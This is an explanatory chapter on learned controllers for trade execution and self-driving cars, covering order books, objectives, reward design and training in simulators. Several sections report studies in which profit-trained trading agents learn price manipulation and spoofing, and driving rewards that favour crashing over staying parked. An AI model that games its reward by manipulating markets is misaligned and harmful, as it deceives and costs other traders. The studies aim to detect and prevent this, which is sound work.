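# Learned Controllers in Financial Trading and Self-Driving Cars: Building, Testing and Assuring Them

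## What a learned trading or driving controller does

A controller is the part of an automated system that maps what the system observes to its next action. In a trading program, the action is an order to an exchange; in a self-driving car, it is a path for the next few seconds. Programmers can write a controller as a set of rules. A learned controller is one whose behaviour they fit to data or to a reward. Many self-driving cars now depend on learned controllers. Some trading algorithms do too, but trading firms publish too little for outsiders to know how many.

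A learned controller might sell 100,000 shares of one company for a fund before the market closes, or drive a car that is coming up behind a cyclist. An observation is what the controller receives at one moment. For the sale, that means the current offers in the market, the time left and the number of shares still unsold; for the car, camera images, perhaps laser and radar readings, its own speed and the route. An action is what the controller puts out, such as offering 2,000 shares a cent above the best price and holding back the rest, or slowing down and passing the cyclist with a wider gap. The objective, or reward, is a number that training raises or lowers as a stand-in for what the operator wants. For the sale, it can be the cash raised per share; for the car, how closely the planned path matches the one a human driver took in the same place.

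### Selling a block of shares

Most exchanges run on an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. *TradeFM* (2026), a paper on modelling trade flow, describes three basic actions. A limit order names a price and rests on the book until somebody accepts it. A market order trades at once against the best resting offers. A cancellation withdraws a resting order. The exchange matches orders by price and then by time of arrival, so among sellers asking the same price, the earliest trades first. The best bid is the highest price any buyer offers, the best ask is the lowest price any seller asks, and the spread is the gap between them.

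Suppose the best bid is $50.00 for 2,000 shares, with bids for 3,000 more at $49.99 and for smaller amounts at lower prices. A market order for all 100,000 shares would fill the bids at both prices, then sell the rest at lower and lower prices. This price movement caused by one's own trading is called market impact. If the fund sells at an average of $49.90, and the price was $50.00 when it decided to sell, its implementation shortfall (the gap between those two prices) is ten cents a share, or $10,000.

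Large sellers therefore split the order up. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a Bank for International Settlements study of currency trading, gives the example of an algorithm that splits a "parent" order of $100 million into 100 "child" orders of $1 million each. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) reports actual figures for share trading, from one large brokerage firm's records covering 961 institutions between 2012 and 2016. The average parent order was for $287,000 and ran for 84 minutes, and 2.3 million parent orders produced over 300 million child orders. The algorithms were standard off-the-shelf products, so the figures describe the task, not how learned controllers perform it.

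Slicing an order also has drawbacks. The market may fall before all the shares are sold, and a limit order may never be filled. BIS calls this the execution trilemma: a trader wants low market impact, low exposure to price moves and certainty of finishing, and has to give up some of one to get more of another. Beason and Wahal found that even passive child orders, which wait for a counterparty, moved prices by 0.84 basis points (hundredths of one percent) within ten seconds of submission, compared with 2.03 for aggressive ones.

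Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, turned the job into a learning problem. Their controller must sell M lots by a deadline, in N steps. At each step it receives what any participant can see (best bid and ask, volumes at nearby prices, recent order flow, the latest price drift) and some private facts: the time, the unsold inventory, and the place of each of its own orders in the queue. Its action is a set of fractions that add up to one. They fix how much of the remaining inventory to sell immediately, how much to post at each of several prices above the best bid, and how much to keep off the book. In one worked illustration all five remaining lots are resting on the book, with the best bid at 100 and the best ask at 101. The controller cancels two of its orders, sells two lots at once to waiting buyers and leaves three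 in the queue. The reward for a step is

(cash received − lots sold × best bid at the start) / M

and training raises the expected sum of these rewards over all N steps. That sum equals the average revenue per lot minus the opening bid, which is a version of implementation shortfall with the sign turned round. Whatever remains at the deadline goes out as a market order, at any price.

All of this is execution, in which somebody has already decided what to sell and how much, and the algorithm decides only how to sell it. A market maker instead quotes prices to buy and to sell, and earns the spread while carrying the risk of the stock it holds. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) explains that a market maker risks losing money to better-informed counterparties, and the spread has to cover those losses. Directional trading is a bet that a price will rise or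 fall, so the choice of what to trade is part of the strategy. High-frequency trading is a looser label for very fast order placement, and it has no precise legal definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). Staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC (2014), argued that it should not include the algorithms that slice up large institutional orders. Because these kinds of trading differ, a result about a market maker's losses may have little bearing on a program that only sells what a fund asks it to sell.

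### From sensors to a path

Driving software has traditionally worked in stages. Perception turns sensor readings into objects and positions, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead or a parked van on the right. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path for the car, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, acknowledge that this division gives each stage a clear technical goal and makes failures fairly easy to interpret. Its weakness is in how the stages connect. A perception module may score well on a detection measure that has little to do with planning, and a planner that works from a list of objects lacks any information the list omits.

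Many developers have therefore turned to end-to-end training, which uses errors in the final driving output to correct the whole system. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end even if it keeps internal stages, provided that learning ties those stages to the final plan. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trains three modules together in this way but keeps them distinct, partly so that engineers can check each one against its own job.

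The engineering body SAE International publishes the usual scale for how much of the driving the software does. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopts that scale in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). At Level 1 a feature assists with either steering or speed; at Level 2 it can control both together. Both levels are driver assistance, and the human has to supervise continuously. The person in the driver's seat is driving even with both feet off the pedals, according to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022).

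Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, hardware and software that together can do the whole driving task on a sustained basis. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 doesn't require this as long as the car stays within stated conditions, and Level 5 would have no such conditions. Under NHTSA's definition, a prototype is already an automated driving system, even with a safety operator on board, if the finished product is meant to do the driving. A UN forum adopted the first global UN rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, and they exclude assisted driving, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The same article cites an International Energy Agency count of about 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, more than double the year before.

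### Copying an expert, or trial and error

Imitation learning trains a controller to reproduce recorded expert actions. Engineers repeatedly feed recorded scenes into the network, compare the path it outputs with the one the human driver took, and adjust the network's weights to shrink the difference. The controller also needs the route as an input, because the same view of a junction can call for a left turn or a right turn. Compounding errors are a harder problem than this ambiguity. If the car drifts half a metre from where a human would have been, the next action is likely to be worse, because human drivers were seldom in that position and the recordings hold few examples of how to recover from it. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors build up until the car leaves its route or hits something. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training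 and those in use.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert. The controller acts and collects rewards, and training makes an action more likely if it led to a higher total reward than usual for that situation. Because the total includes later rewards, selling a few lots at a poor price now can be the right action if it avoids having to dump many more at the deadline.

Reinforcement learning needs a setting where the controller can make mistakes. Letting a car learn by crashing on public roads would be unacceptable, and Guan and colleagues find reinforcement learning less dominant than imitation in driving research. They see it mainly as a supplement that teaches a controller to recover from its own errors. Trading has a related difficulty. Cheridito and Weiss note that recorded market data can show a simulated sale using up the buy orders on the book, but not how other traders would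 have changed their behaviour. They trained their controller in an artificial market whose simulated traders do respond, and it beat the standard strategies there. How far this result carries over to a real exchange is an open question.

### What "narrow" means

Both kinds of controller are narrow in that each has one task, one operating domain and one measured objective. The operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which the controller may act. For a car, these are roads, weather and speeds. For an execution algorithm, the parent order sets much of the domain. In Beason and Wahal's data, the client specifies the stock, whether to buy or sell, the number of shares and the start and end times, and can add a limit price and a cap on the order's share of market volume. The algorithm does not decide whether the fund should be selling, just as the car does not choose the passenger's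 destination.

A controller's job can be narrow and still be complex. A single city holds more odd situations than anyone could list, and limiting a system to a stated domain gives protection only if something checks that the system is still inside it. But a narrow job is easier to test, because testers can specify the task, the conditions and the measure of performance.

A narrow job does not have to involve learning, either. Cheridito and Weiss used a standard industry rule as one of their benchmarks. It divides the block into equal pieces, posts one piece at each time step, and sells any leftovers at the deadline. Anyone can read that rule and predict what it will do. A learned policy is a large set of fitted numbers, and engineers find out what it does mostly by running it. They accept this because the rules for some jobs are very hard to write. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov,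 told Understanding AI that no list of variables is enough to make a good driver.

Many of the famous trading accidents involved hand-written code. They do not show what a network might learn wrongly from its data, but they are relevant to limits and oversight. A mistaken order for ten million shares does the same damage whether a rule or a network produced it. A cap on order size works on both, as does a person with the authority to switch the program off. According to Aldridge's summary of the research, high-frequency traders did not trigger the flash crash of May 2010 but amplified it as liquidity (the ease of trading at a stable price) disappeared. Learned software, like hand-written software, can work as its designers intended and still make a bad market worse.

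### How the two settings differ

One second of bad driving can cause a collision, which no later action can undo. Trading losses more often build up order by order. A person may still not have time to step in, because individual actions can come far too fast to follow, even within an 84-minute parent order. Aldridge cites measurements from the London Stock Exchange in which races between traders last microseconds. A seller can at least cancel a resting order, or buy back mistakenly sold shares at the new price, which limits the damage to a financial loss.

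Trading and driving errors also harm different people. A fund's investors pay for poor execution, though a disorderly market can spread losses to others trading in it. A driving error can injure cyclists as well as the passenger, though only the passenger chose the ride.

Other traders have a reason to work out what a trading controller is doing, because anyone who detects a large sale in progress can profit by selling ahead of it. Beason and Wahal say the whole point of an execution algorithm is to trade with enough noise that the child orders do not reveal the parent order. Drivers and pedestrians also react to a self-driving car, but mostly to avoid a collision. A trading controller may therefore stop working because it has become predictable, which is a much smaller worry for a driving controller.

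The public record is also lopsided. Institutions keep their trading data private because they fear faster rivals, and brokers protect their designs, so Beason and Wahal's access to one firm's records was unusual. In the United States, carmakers and operators must report serious crashes to NHTSA within five days, though they may ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. Crash rates therefore cannot be calculated from the reports alone, and ranking companies by number of crashes would penalise those that drive most.

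Work on either kind of controller follows roughly the same order. The operator states the objective. Engineers train the controller on recordings or in simulation, then test it on situations it was not trained on. They add runtime limits, which are checks outside the policy that can block, change or stop its actions. Someone with authority at the firm or a regulator then reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the controller for a stated use. After release, the operator watches for faults the tests missed, and correcting one often means revising the training data or the objective.

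## Stating the objective, and what it leaves out

Training adjusts a controller to raise a numerical score and doesn't account for anything the score omits, so the controller can score well while doing something its operator never wanted. Companies rarely publish their training objectives, so outsiders know about badly written ones mostly from academic papers, nearly all of which used simulated roads or markets.

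### The cost of selling fast and the risk of selling slowly

Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published the standard objective for execution in 2001. It adds a penalty for risk to the expected cost of a sale. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, write it as a quantity for the seller to minimise:

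expected shortfall + (λ/2) × variance of the shortfall

The shortfall is the implementation shortfall in dollars. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely the result would scatter if the price took a different random path each time. The seller chooses λ (lambda). When λ is zero, only the average cost counts. With a higher λ, the seller accepts a higher average cost in exchange for a more predictable result.

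Suppose a fund sells 100,000 shares at an even pace, and the price it receives is $0.00001 lower for every share per minute it sells. If the sale takes ten minutes, the fund sells 10,000 shares a minute, receives ten cents less per share and loses $10,000. If the sale takes 100 minutes, it sells 1,000 shares a minute, receives one cent less per share and loses $1,000. The cost is a × q² / T, where a is the price reduction for each share per minute ($0.00001 here), q is the number of shares and T is the length of the sale in minutes. The model also includes a lasting fall in the price as the selling goes on, but this costs a lone seller the same amount at any pace.

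Risk, by contrast, rises as the sale takes longer. If the share's volatility is $0.02 per square-root minute, the price typically moves by two cents in one minute and by twenty cents in a hundred minutes. The fund bears this risk only on the shares it still holds, so the standard deviation for the whole sale is 0.02 × q × √(T/3). The last column below gives the full objective with λ set to 0.00015.

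| Length of sale | Expected cost | Standard deviation | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $10,000 | about $3,650 | 11,000 |
| 32 minutes | $3,125 | about $6,530 | 6,325 |
| 100 minutes | $1,000 | about $11,550 | 11,000 |

At this λ the shortest and longest sales score the same, and a sale of about half an hour beats both. Without the risk term, a slower sale always beats a faster one, so 100 minutes beats 32, and 200 would beat 100. The chance of a sharp fall during the wait then does not affect the score, because in the model a sharp rise is equally likely and the two cancel out in the average.

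Some current research omits the risk term. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained pairs of selling controllers on expected shortfall alone. This did little harm in their experiment because each controller had to finish within ten periods and they had set random price movements to almost zero. The reward in Cheridito and Weiss's study also has no risk term and relies on a deadline. A deadline is a crude substitute because it allows the same exposure on a calm day and a volatile one. The right λ depends on how much uncertainty the fund's investors will accept, so it cannot be estimated from market data.

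Other simple targets have similar gaps. A hand-written selling program that ran during the flash crash of May 2010 was set to sell a fixed share of trading volume, regardless of price or time.

### Paying a market maker to hold less stock

A market maker's objective needs a correction too. A common form is

reward = change in (cash + stock × current price) − φ × stock²

where φ (phi) sets the charge for carrying stock. Suppose a market maker earns two cents a share on 100 shares that it buys and then sells, for a profit of $2. If it instead holds 5,000 shares while the price rises ten cents, it makes $500, as much as 250 of those round trips. A controller that trains on profit alone in a rising market may therefore learn to hoard stock, which is directional trading and no longer the job its operator gave it.

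The penalty discourages the controller from holding large positions. It grows with the square of the holding, so with φ at $0.00001 per minute, the penalty is ten cents a minute for 100 shares and $250 a minute for 5,000. Small, unavoidable positions therefore incur almost no penalty. If φ is too high, the best policy is to stop quoting, since a market maker with no stock incurs no penalty. If the penalty applied only to stock held at the close, the controller could run a large position all day and sell it in the last few minutes.

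### Rewards for driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving controllers. They studied ten of them closely and wrote to the researchers for details the papers had left out. They also devised eight sanity checks for a reward. Four detect definite faults: rewarding a method instead of a result, scoring a worse trip above a better one, accepting too much risk, and leaving a loophole that a controller can learn to exploit. The other four detect warning signs, such as an outcome that the designer forgot or counted twice, weights tuned by trial and error, or an incomplete description of the problem.

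At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which gives extra points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane. One reward penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Shaping can speed up learning, and there are known ways to guarantee that it doesn't change which policy scores best. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee.

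Trial and error was just as common. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted the weights or terms until the controller drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way may suit one learning algorithm and set of test roads but have unknown effects elsewhere.

Another check is whether a reward scores a car that crashes halfway to its destination below one that never leaves its parking space, as anyone would want. The scores could be calculated for nine of the ten rewards, and under seven of those the crash scored higher. In the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the controller earned one point per metre, so a car that crashed after 500 metres scored about 501 and a parked car scored zero. Knox and colleagues report that the damage term for a total wreck subtracted only 0.00002 points, as much as the car earned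 by moving 0.02 millimetres. A crash also ended the trip, and with it the chance to earn points for the remaining distance, so a controller that was already driving still had some incentive to avoid one.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward can score a crash below staying parked and still favour driving when crashes are far too frequent. Knox and colleagues measure this by finding the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average score. Suppose a controller earns +1 per kilometre on a 10 km trip, a crash scores −100 and staying parked scores 0. If a crashed trip earns nothing for distance, ten completed trips offset one crash, so driving breaks even at one crash in 11 trips and scores better than staying parked at any lower crash rate. Knox and colleagues assume that the crash comes halfway, so the failed trip still earns five points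 for distance and the break-even rate becomes one crash in 10.5 trips, or one every 100 km.

At one point per kilometre, the penalty therefore has to be about as large as the number of kilometres per crash that the operator demands. An operator who tolerates one crash per 800,000 km needs a penalty of about 800,000 points. The break-even crash rate also depends on the score for staying parked. Several of the reviewed rewards deduct points for every moment that passes, to get the controller moving. If staying parked loses 10 points in the example, driving breaks even at one crash in 5.5 trips, which is double the crash rate without the deduction.

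Only two of the nine rewards scored the crash below staying parked. One broke even at a crash every 0.11 km and the other at a crash every 1.02 km. The second was the strictest of the nine, yet a controller could pass it while crashing 2,000 times as often as the review's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

One practical argument for small penalties is that an untrained controller crashes constantly, so if each crash carries a huge penalty, it may learn to stay still and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but think designers can avoid it by starting with a fairly competent controller or by raising the penalty to its true value as training goes on. Another difficulty is that a controller meeting the 800,000 km standard would complete about 80,000 of these trips between crashes, so its average score would depend on an event that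 rarely occurs in training.

All nine rewards came from research in simulators, one of them a racing game, so we can't infer from them what robotaxi companies use. But they show how easily a sensible-looking scoring system can imply a crash rate nobody would choose.

### Weights, rankings and human examples

Most of these rewards are weighted sums, and the weights have to convert between things with no common unit. Knox and colleagues found that the individual terms are also hard to write. One natural measure of progress, the fraction of the route covered, gives the same score to a taxi service that drops every passenger halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

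One proposal is to express every outcome in money. Governments already do this for small risks of death, using the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone is valued at $11.60. This makes the weights explicit and open to argument, but someone still has to set a dollar value on frightening a passenger or breaking a traffic law.

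In a 2019 paper, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed ranking the rules instead, in what they called a rulebook. Each rule measures how badly a path violates it, and a lower-ranked rule decides between two paths only when the higher ones do not. If avoiding people ranks above staying on one's own side of the road, staying in lane can never make up for hitting someone, and the designer doesn't have to set relative weights for the two rules. The order can also be partial, with some pairs of rules left unranked.

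Strict ranking handles small risks badly, however. Every trip carries some chance of a collision, so if the top rule is to minimize that chance, the car should stay parked. Engineers can avoid this by treating risks below some threshold as zero, but to set the threshold they have to decide how many crashes are acceptable, just as they did with the weighted sum.

Designers can also try to learn the values from human driving. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which recorded trips would score well. Knox and colleagues point out that the traditional methods learn only the weights, so the designer still has to list what matters. Neural networks can relax that requirement, but there is no obvious way to check a learned reward without already knowing the right one. Ordinary recordings also contain few crashes and plenty of speeding. They are probably a better guide to comfortable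 following distances than to the right penalty for a collision.

### Trading controllers that learned to manipulate prices

In trading, profit is easy to measure, but the main thing a profit objective leaves out is how the controller earns it. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, built an artificial market with 900 simulated traders and one AI trader. The AI trader's strategy was a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. A genetic algorithm kept the most profitable lists, then recombined and altered them to make new ones. It ran for 1,500 generations of 10,000 lists each, or 15 million simulated sessions.

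The winning list bought heavily near the start, which pushed the price up. Simulated traders who followed trends then pushed it higher, and the AI trader sold at the top. Mizuta had specified only the objective, profit, and not a strategy. In a second version, the AI trader's orders could not move the price, as in a backtest, so it had no way to discover manipulation. It bought while the price was below the share's underlying value. But a controller trained in a simulator whose traders react, like the one Cheridito and Weiss used for execution, can also learn manipulation.

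Mizuta ran the procedure only once. Every candidate list faced the same traders making the same random choices, so the winner was fitted to a single session and could not have responded to a different one. The simulated traders were also easily swayed by price movements, because the model drew their weights on past price trends from a range up to 100 and their weights on underlying value from a range up to 1. The result shows that profit-seeking can lead to manipulation, which was Mizuta's aim, but it does not show how often this would happen.

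*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studies a different scheme. A benchmark is a reference price or rate, often calculated from actual trades, that other contracts use to settle payments. The simulated manipulator held contracts outside the market that gained value if the benchmark moved, and some of its strategies came from deep reinforcement learning. It did worse in the market, but its gains on the outside contracts more than made up for this. People outside the market who held the opposite side of those contracts would bear the loss. Unlike in Mizuta's experiment, the designers had built the motive to manipulate into the objective. The study also suggests that a supervisor who looked only at trading profits might mistake the manipulator for a clumsy trader.

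There is less evidence from real exchanges. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) describes a simple mathematical model of when a learning algorithm will learn to spoof, which means placing orders it intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Data from Nasdaq met the model's conditions. This is a reason to take the simulations seriously, but it does not show that any algorithm has learned to spoof on Nasdaq.

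### Training a controller not to spoof

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested a remedy in a simulated market with 1,000 fairly simple traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from the balance of orders on the book. Byrd first added a hand-written spoofer, which bought shares, placed further buy orders just below the best bid to suggest strong demand, waited for the price to rise, then sold its shares and cancelled the orders. Byrd then used recordings of its behaviour to train a neural network to recognise spoofing from a sequence of 20 actions. On sequences outside its training data, the network raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

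Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a controller that learned by trial and error to maximise profit, after small transaction costs. One version could only buy at the market price, sell or wait. An unconstrained version could also place resting buy orders and cancel them, and it learned to spoof with no prompting. Two guided versions had the same freedom but used the detector during learning. In the first, the detector reduced the reward for a profitable sale:

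adjusted reward = reward × (1 − detector score)

The detector score runs from 0 to 1, so a sale that followed obvious spoofing earned almost no reward. In the second method, the detector scored each possible action before the controller chose one, which made the controller less likely to choose actions that would complete a spoofing pattern. The table gives daily averages.

| Controller | Detector score | Its profit | Result for each fast trader |
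|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unconstrained | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Guided through rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Guided through action choice | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Guidance removed most of the apparent spoofing and kept about a third of the profit. Byrd concludes that the guided controllers earned well without learning to spoof. The last column makes me less sure -

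 the guided controllers still cost each fast trader nearly fifty times as much as the restricted one did. That could be ordinary competition from a controller with more kinds of order to use, or it could be a form of manipulation that the detector misses. Byrd's design cannot settle this, because the same detector guided the training and judged the outcome. Byrd acknowledges that the method can suppress only behaviour the detector recognises, and the detector had learned from one family of hand-written spoofers.

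### Better rewards and outside limits

Byrd's restricted controller could not spoof, whatever its reward favored, because an outside limit left it with no orders to cancel. But it earned about a fiftieth of what the guided controllers did, and the limit also ruled out legitimate cancellations. Cheridito and Weiss's execution controller, for example, cancels resting orders when it switches to selling at once.

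A reward works best for things the operator is willing to trade against each other, such as a few cents against a little more risk, or a minute of travel time against a smoother ride. It protects much less well against rare disasters, because the penalty has to be enormous and the event seldom occurs in training. For those, a limit outside the policy is usually better, provided that engineers can define and measure what they want to prevent, such as excessive order size, stock held or vehicle speed.

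Spoofing is harder to limit in this way, because the same cancellation can be honest or deceptive depending on the reason for it and what came before. US law defines the offence by the trader's intent to cancel, and Byrd notes that the regulator's guidance excludes reckless conduct. A firm whose controller learned to spoof by accident might therefore not have broken the rule. Until detectors are more reliable, such a firm would need a reward that discourages the pattern, a cap on how much the controller can cancel, and people who check its orders for tricks that the reward and the cap don't prevent.

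## Training a trading controller

A trading controller needs far more practice than a firm could afford to give it using real orders, so developers train it on recorded market data, simulated markets or both. The most detailed public accounts of this training are academic studies run in simulators. Banks and exchanges that use learned controllers on real orders describe them mainly in announcements, interviews and filings, and outsiders can check little of what they claim.

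### Learning from recorded orders

In 2006, Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, of the University of Pennsylvania and the bank Lehman Brothers, published *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*, which they called the first large-scale study of the subject. They used 18 months of orders in Amazon, Nvidia and Qualcomm shares from INET, an electronic exchange, training the controller on 12 months and testing it on the other six. The controller had to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares within two or eight minutes.

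The controller always received the time left and the number of shares left, both rounded to a few levels. With four levels of each, it counted a 10,000-share order in blocks of 2,500 and made a decision every 30 seconds during a two-minute sale. Some versions also received market features, such as the spread or recent trading volume, reduced to levels like low, medium and high. At each decision, the controller chose only a price. It then withdrew its previous order and offered all the remaining shares at the new price, which could be high enough to wait for a better deal or low enough to sell at once. At the deadline, it sold any remaining shares at the prices buyers were offering. The cost was the gap between the price it obtained and the midpoint of the best bid and ask at the start.

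With so few situations, the researchers could keep a table holding one estimated cost for each action in each situation. They filled it in backwards from the deadline. When no time remains, the controller has to sell everything immediately, so the recorded book gives the cost. One step earlier, the cost of each possible price is the immediate cost plus the cost, already worked out, of the situation it leads to. Each trial then updates an average:

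new estimate = (n × old estimate + cost in this trial) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of earlier trials of that action in that situation. The cost in this trial is calculated as if the controller chooses the cheapest known action from the next step onwards. If an action has averaged 10 basis points over four trials and costs 15 in the fifth, the new estimate is 11.

The learned policies, which used only the time and shares left, cut trading costs by 27 to 36 percent compared with a simpler strategy that posted all the shares at one well-chosen price and sold the leftovers at the deadline. The policies set lower prices when many shares remained or time was short. Adding the bid-ask spread as an input cut costs by another 8 percent, and adding a combination of three market features cut them by nearly 13 percent. Adding the balance between buy and sell volume in the order book cut costs by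 only 0.13 percent. The balance predicted costs well, but the best price to offer was the same whatever the balance was.

### Learning in a simulated market

Cheridito and Weiss gave their execution controller many more choices. It can spread its unsold lots over several prices at once, and it tracks its place in each queue, which creates far too many situations for a table. They used a neural network instead. The network receives the observation and produces six numbers, one for selling immediately and one for each of five prices above the best bid. Training adds some randomness to each number, and a formula turns the results, x₀ to x₅, into fractions of the remaining lots:

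fraction for option k = e^(xₖ) / (1 + e^(x₀) + … + e^(x₅))

The controller keeps any remaining lots off the book. At the start of training, all six numbers are close to −1, so before randomness is added, the controller holds back about 31 percent of its lots and assigns about 11 percent to each of the other options. Cheridito and Weiss chose this cautious start so that early practice sales would often last until the deadline, giving the controller experience of the whole period.

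The randomness makes the controller try different allocations. To judge them, a second network, called the critic, predicts the total reward still to come from each situation. After a simulated sale, training compares that prediction with the result:

advantage = reward collected from this step onwards − reward the critic predicted

If the critic predicted a reward of 0.2 and the controller received 0.9, the advantage is 0.7, and training makes the controller more likely to choose that allocation in similar conditions. A negative advantage makes it less likely to do so. Without the critic, a good decision in a falling market could look worse than a bad decision in a rising one. The randomness in the controller's choices shrinks during training, and the finished controller uses none.

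Training took 400 updates, each based on 1,280 simulated sales. The 512,000 sales lasted 150 seconds each and would fill about 13 years of US stock-market hours if run one after another. A workstation running 128 markets in parallel simulated them in less than two hours.

Cheridito and Weiss built three markets of increasing difficulty. One has only noise traders, who place and cancel orders at random. The next adds tactical traders, who respond to the imbalance on the book:

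imbalance = (buy volume − sell volume) / (buy volume + sell volume)

The weight given to volume roughly halves with each price step away from the best price. When sell orders dominate, tactical traders sell too and cancel some of their buy orders. The last market adds a strategic trader who, depending on a coin toss, either buys or sells steadily throughout.

The controller had to sell 20 or 60 lots in total, making ten decisions 15 seconds apart. About 100 lots trade over the same period in the first two markets and about 150 in the third. One benchmark posts the whole block at the best ask at the start and sells whatever remains at the deadline. The other posts equal slices, which is the standard industry rule. The table shows the average result per lot over 10,000 simulated sales, in ticks above or below the opening bid. A tick is the smallest price step, often one cent.

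| Simulated traders | Lots | All posted at the start | Equal slices | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 20 | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.61 |
| Noise | 60 | −1.09 | −1.40 | −0.72 |
| Noise and tactical | 20 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Noise and tactical | 60 | −3.36 | −0.96 | −0.25 |
| Noise, tactical and strategic | 20 | −1.64 | −0.36 | 1.13 |
| Noise, tactical and strategic | 60 | −2.51 | −1.45 | 0.23 |

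The learned controller beat both benchmarks in every row, and again in a further test with 300-second sales. Its lead was smallest with 20 lots and only noise traders, where posting everything at the start already worked well. When tactical traders were present, it kept much of a large order off the book to avoid provoking them. It sold faster when a strategic trader was selling and waited when one was buying. Results of single sales varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 2.2 ticks, so the advantage would show up reliably only over many sales.

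The benchmarks were fairly weak because neither adjusts to what other traders do. A hand-written program that also watched recent orders would have been a harder test. Cheridito and Weiss trained a separate controller for each row and tested it in the same kind of market with new random draws, so no controller faced unfamiliar traders. They took the rates of random orders from an earlier study but multiplied cancellations by 100, which shortened the queues and sped up the simulation. Because the controller relies on its place in the queue, a different policy might be best with longer queues.

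### What a recording leaves out

A recording of past trading can show which buy orders a controller's sale would have used up, but not which other buyers would have withdrawn after seeing the sale, or which sellers would have cut their prices to trade first. Cheridito and Weiss call the sale's removal of buy orders direct impact and other traders' responses indirect impact.

Nevmyvaka and colleagues left out both direct and indirect impact during training. After each simulated trade, they went back to the recorded order book as if the trade had not happened. This greatly reduced the data they needed, because any recorded moment could serve as practice for every combination of time and shares left. In testing, they kept the controller's effect on the book, and they took the good results as evidence that the shortcut was roughly valid. The results support ignoring direct impact in training,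 at least for orders of the size tested in three heavily traded shares. They provide little evidence about indirect impact, because the other traders' orders in the test still came from the recording and could not respond.

Cheridito and Weiss's results suggest that the market's response to a controller can change which strategy does better. When the controller trades 60 lots in a market with only noise traders, who ignore it, posting the whole order at the start does better than splitting it into equal slices. Once tactical traders can respond, posting everything at the start does worse by 2.4 ticks a lot. A developer who tested both strategies only in the first market would choose the wrong one for the second. Random orders were 15 percent less frequent in the market with tactical traders, so the response may not explain the whole difference.

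Developers have four main ways to build a training market. Market replay, the method Nevmyvaka and colleagues used, feeds recorded orders and the controller's own orders through a matching program. It keeps the detail of real trading, but it understates the cost of large orders because the recorded traders don't react to them.

Replay with an impact model is meant to correct this by shifting later prices after each simulated trade, using an amount estimated from past trades. That estimate is an average over orders that earlier traders placed in conditions they thought suitable, so it may be badly wrong for a controller that trades differently. A model that shifts prices only after completed trades also assumes that a resting order has no effect on the price. In Cheridito and Weiss's market with tactical traders, a resting sell order for 60 lots pushed the price down considerably, because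 those traders saw the imbalance and started selling.

An agent-based simulator replaces the recording with simulated traders who can respond. ABIDES, which David Byrd and colleagues presented in 2020, uses traders whose rules are written by hand. Cheridito and Weiss list *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Yadh Hafsi and Edoardo Vittori, among the studies that trained execution controllers with simulated traders, but they consider its observations and actions too limited. Designers of these simulators have to guess how traders behave, however, and a controller may learn to exploit the guesses. Mizuta's AI trader, for example, profited by pushing prices up for trend-followers whose behavior came from the simulator's design.

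Generative order-book models are neural networks trained on recordings to produce a plausible next order from the orders before it. The controller's orders become part of that history, so the model can respond to them, and it can pick up patterns that no designer would think to write down. But the model learns which orders tend to follow others, which can differ from what an order causes. If heavy selling by funds in the recordings mostly followed bad news, the model may produce a price fall after any heavy selling, even without news. It also has few examples to draw on when the controller does something rare in the recordings. And because it builds on its own earlier output, small errors can accumulate over a long simulation.

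Trading with real orders removes the need to guess how other traders will respond. But it is slow and expensive, and it doesn't show what would have happened if the controller had acted differently.

### Changing markets and rare crises

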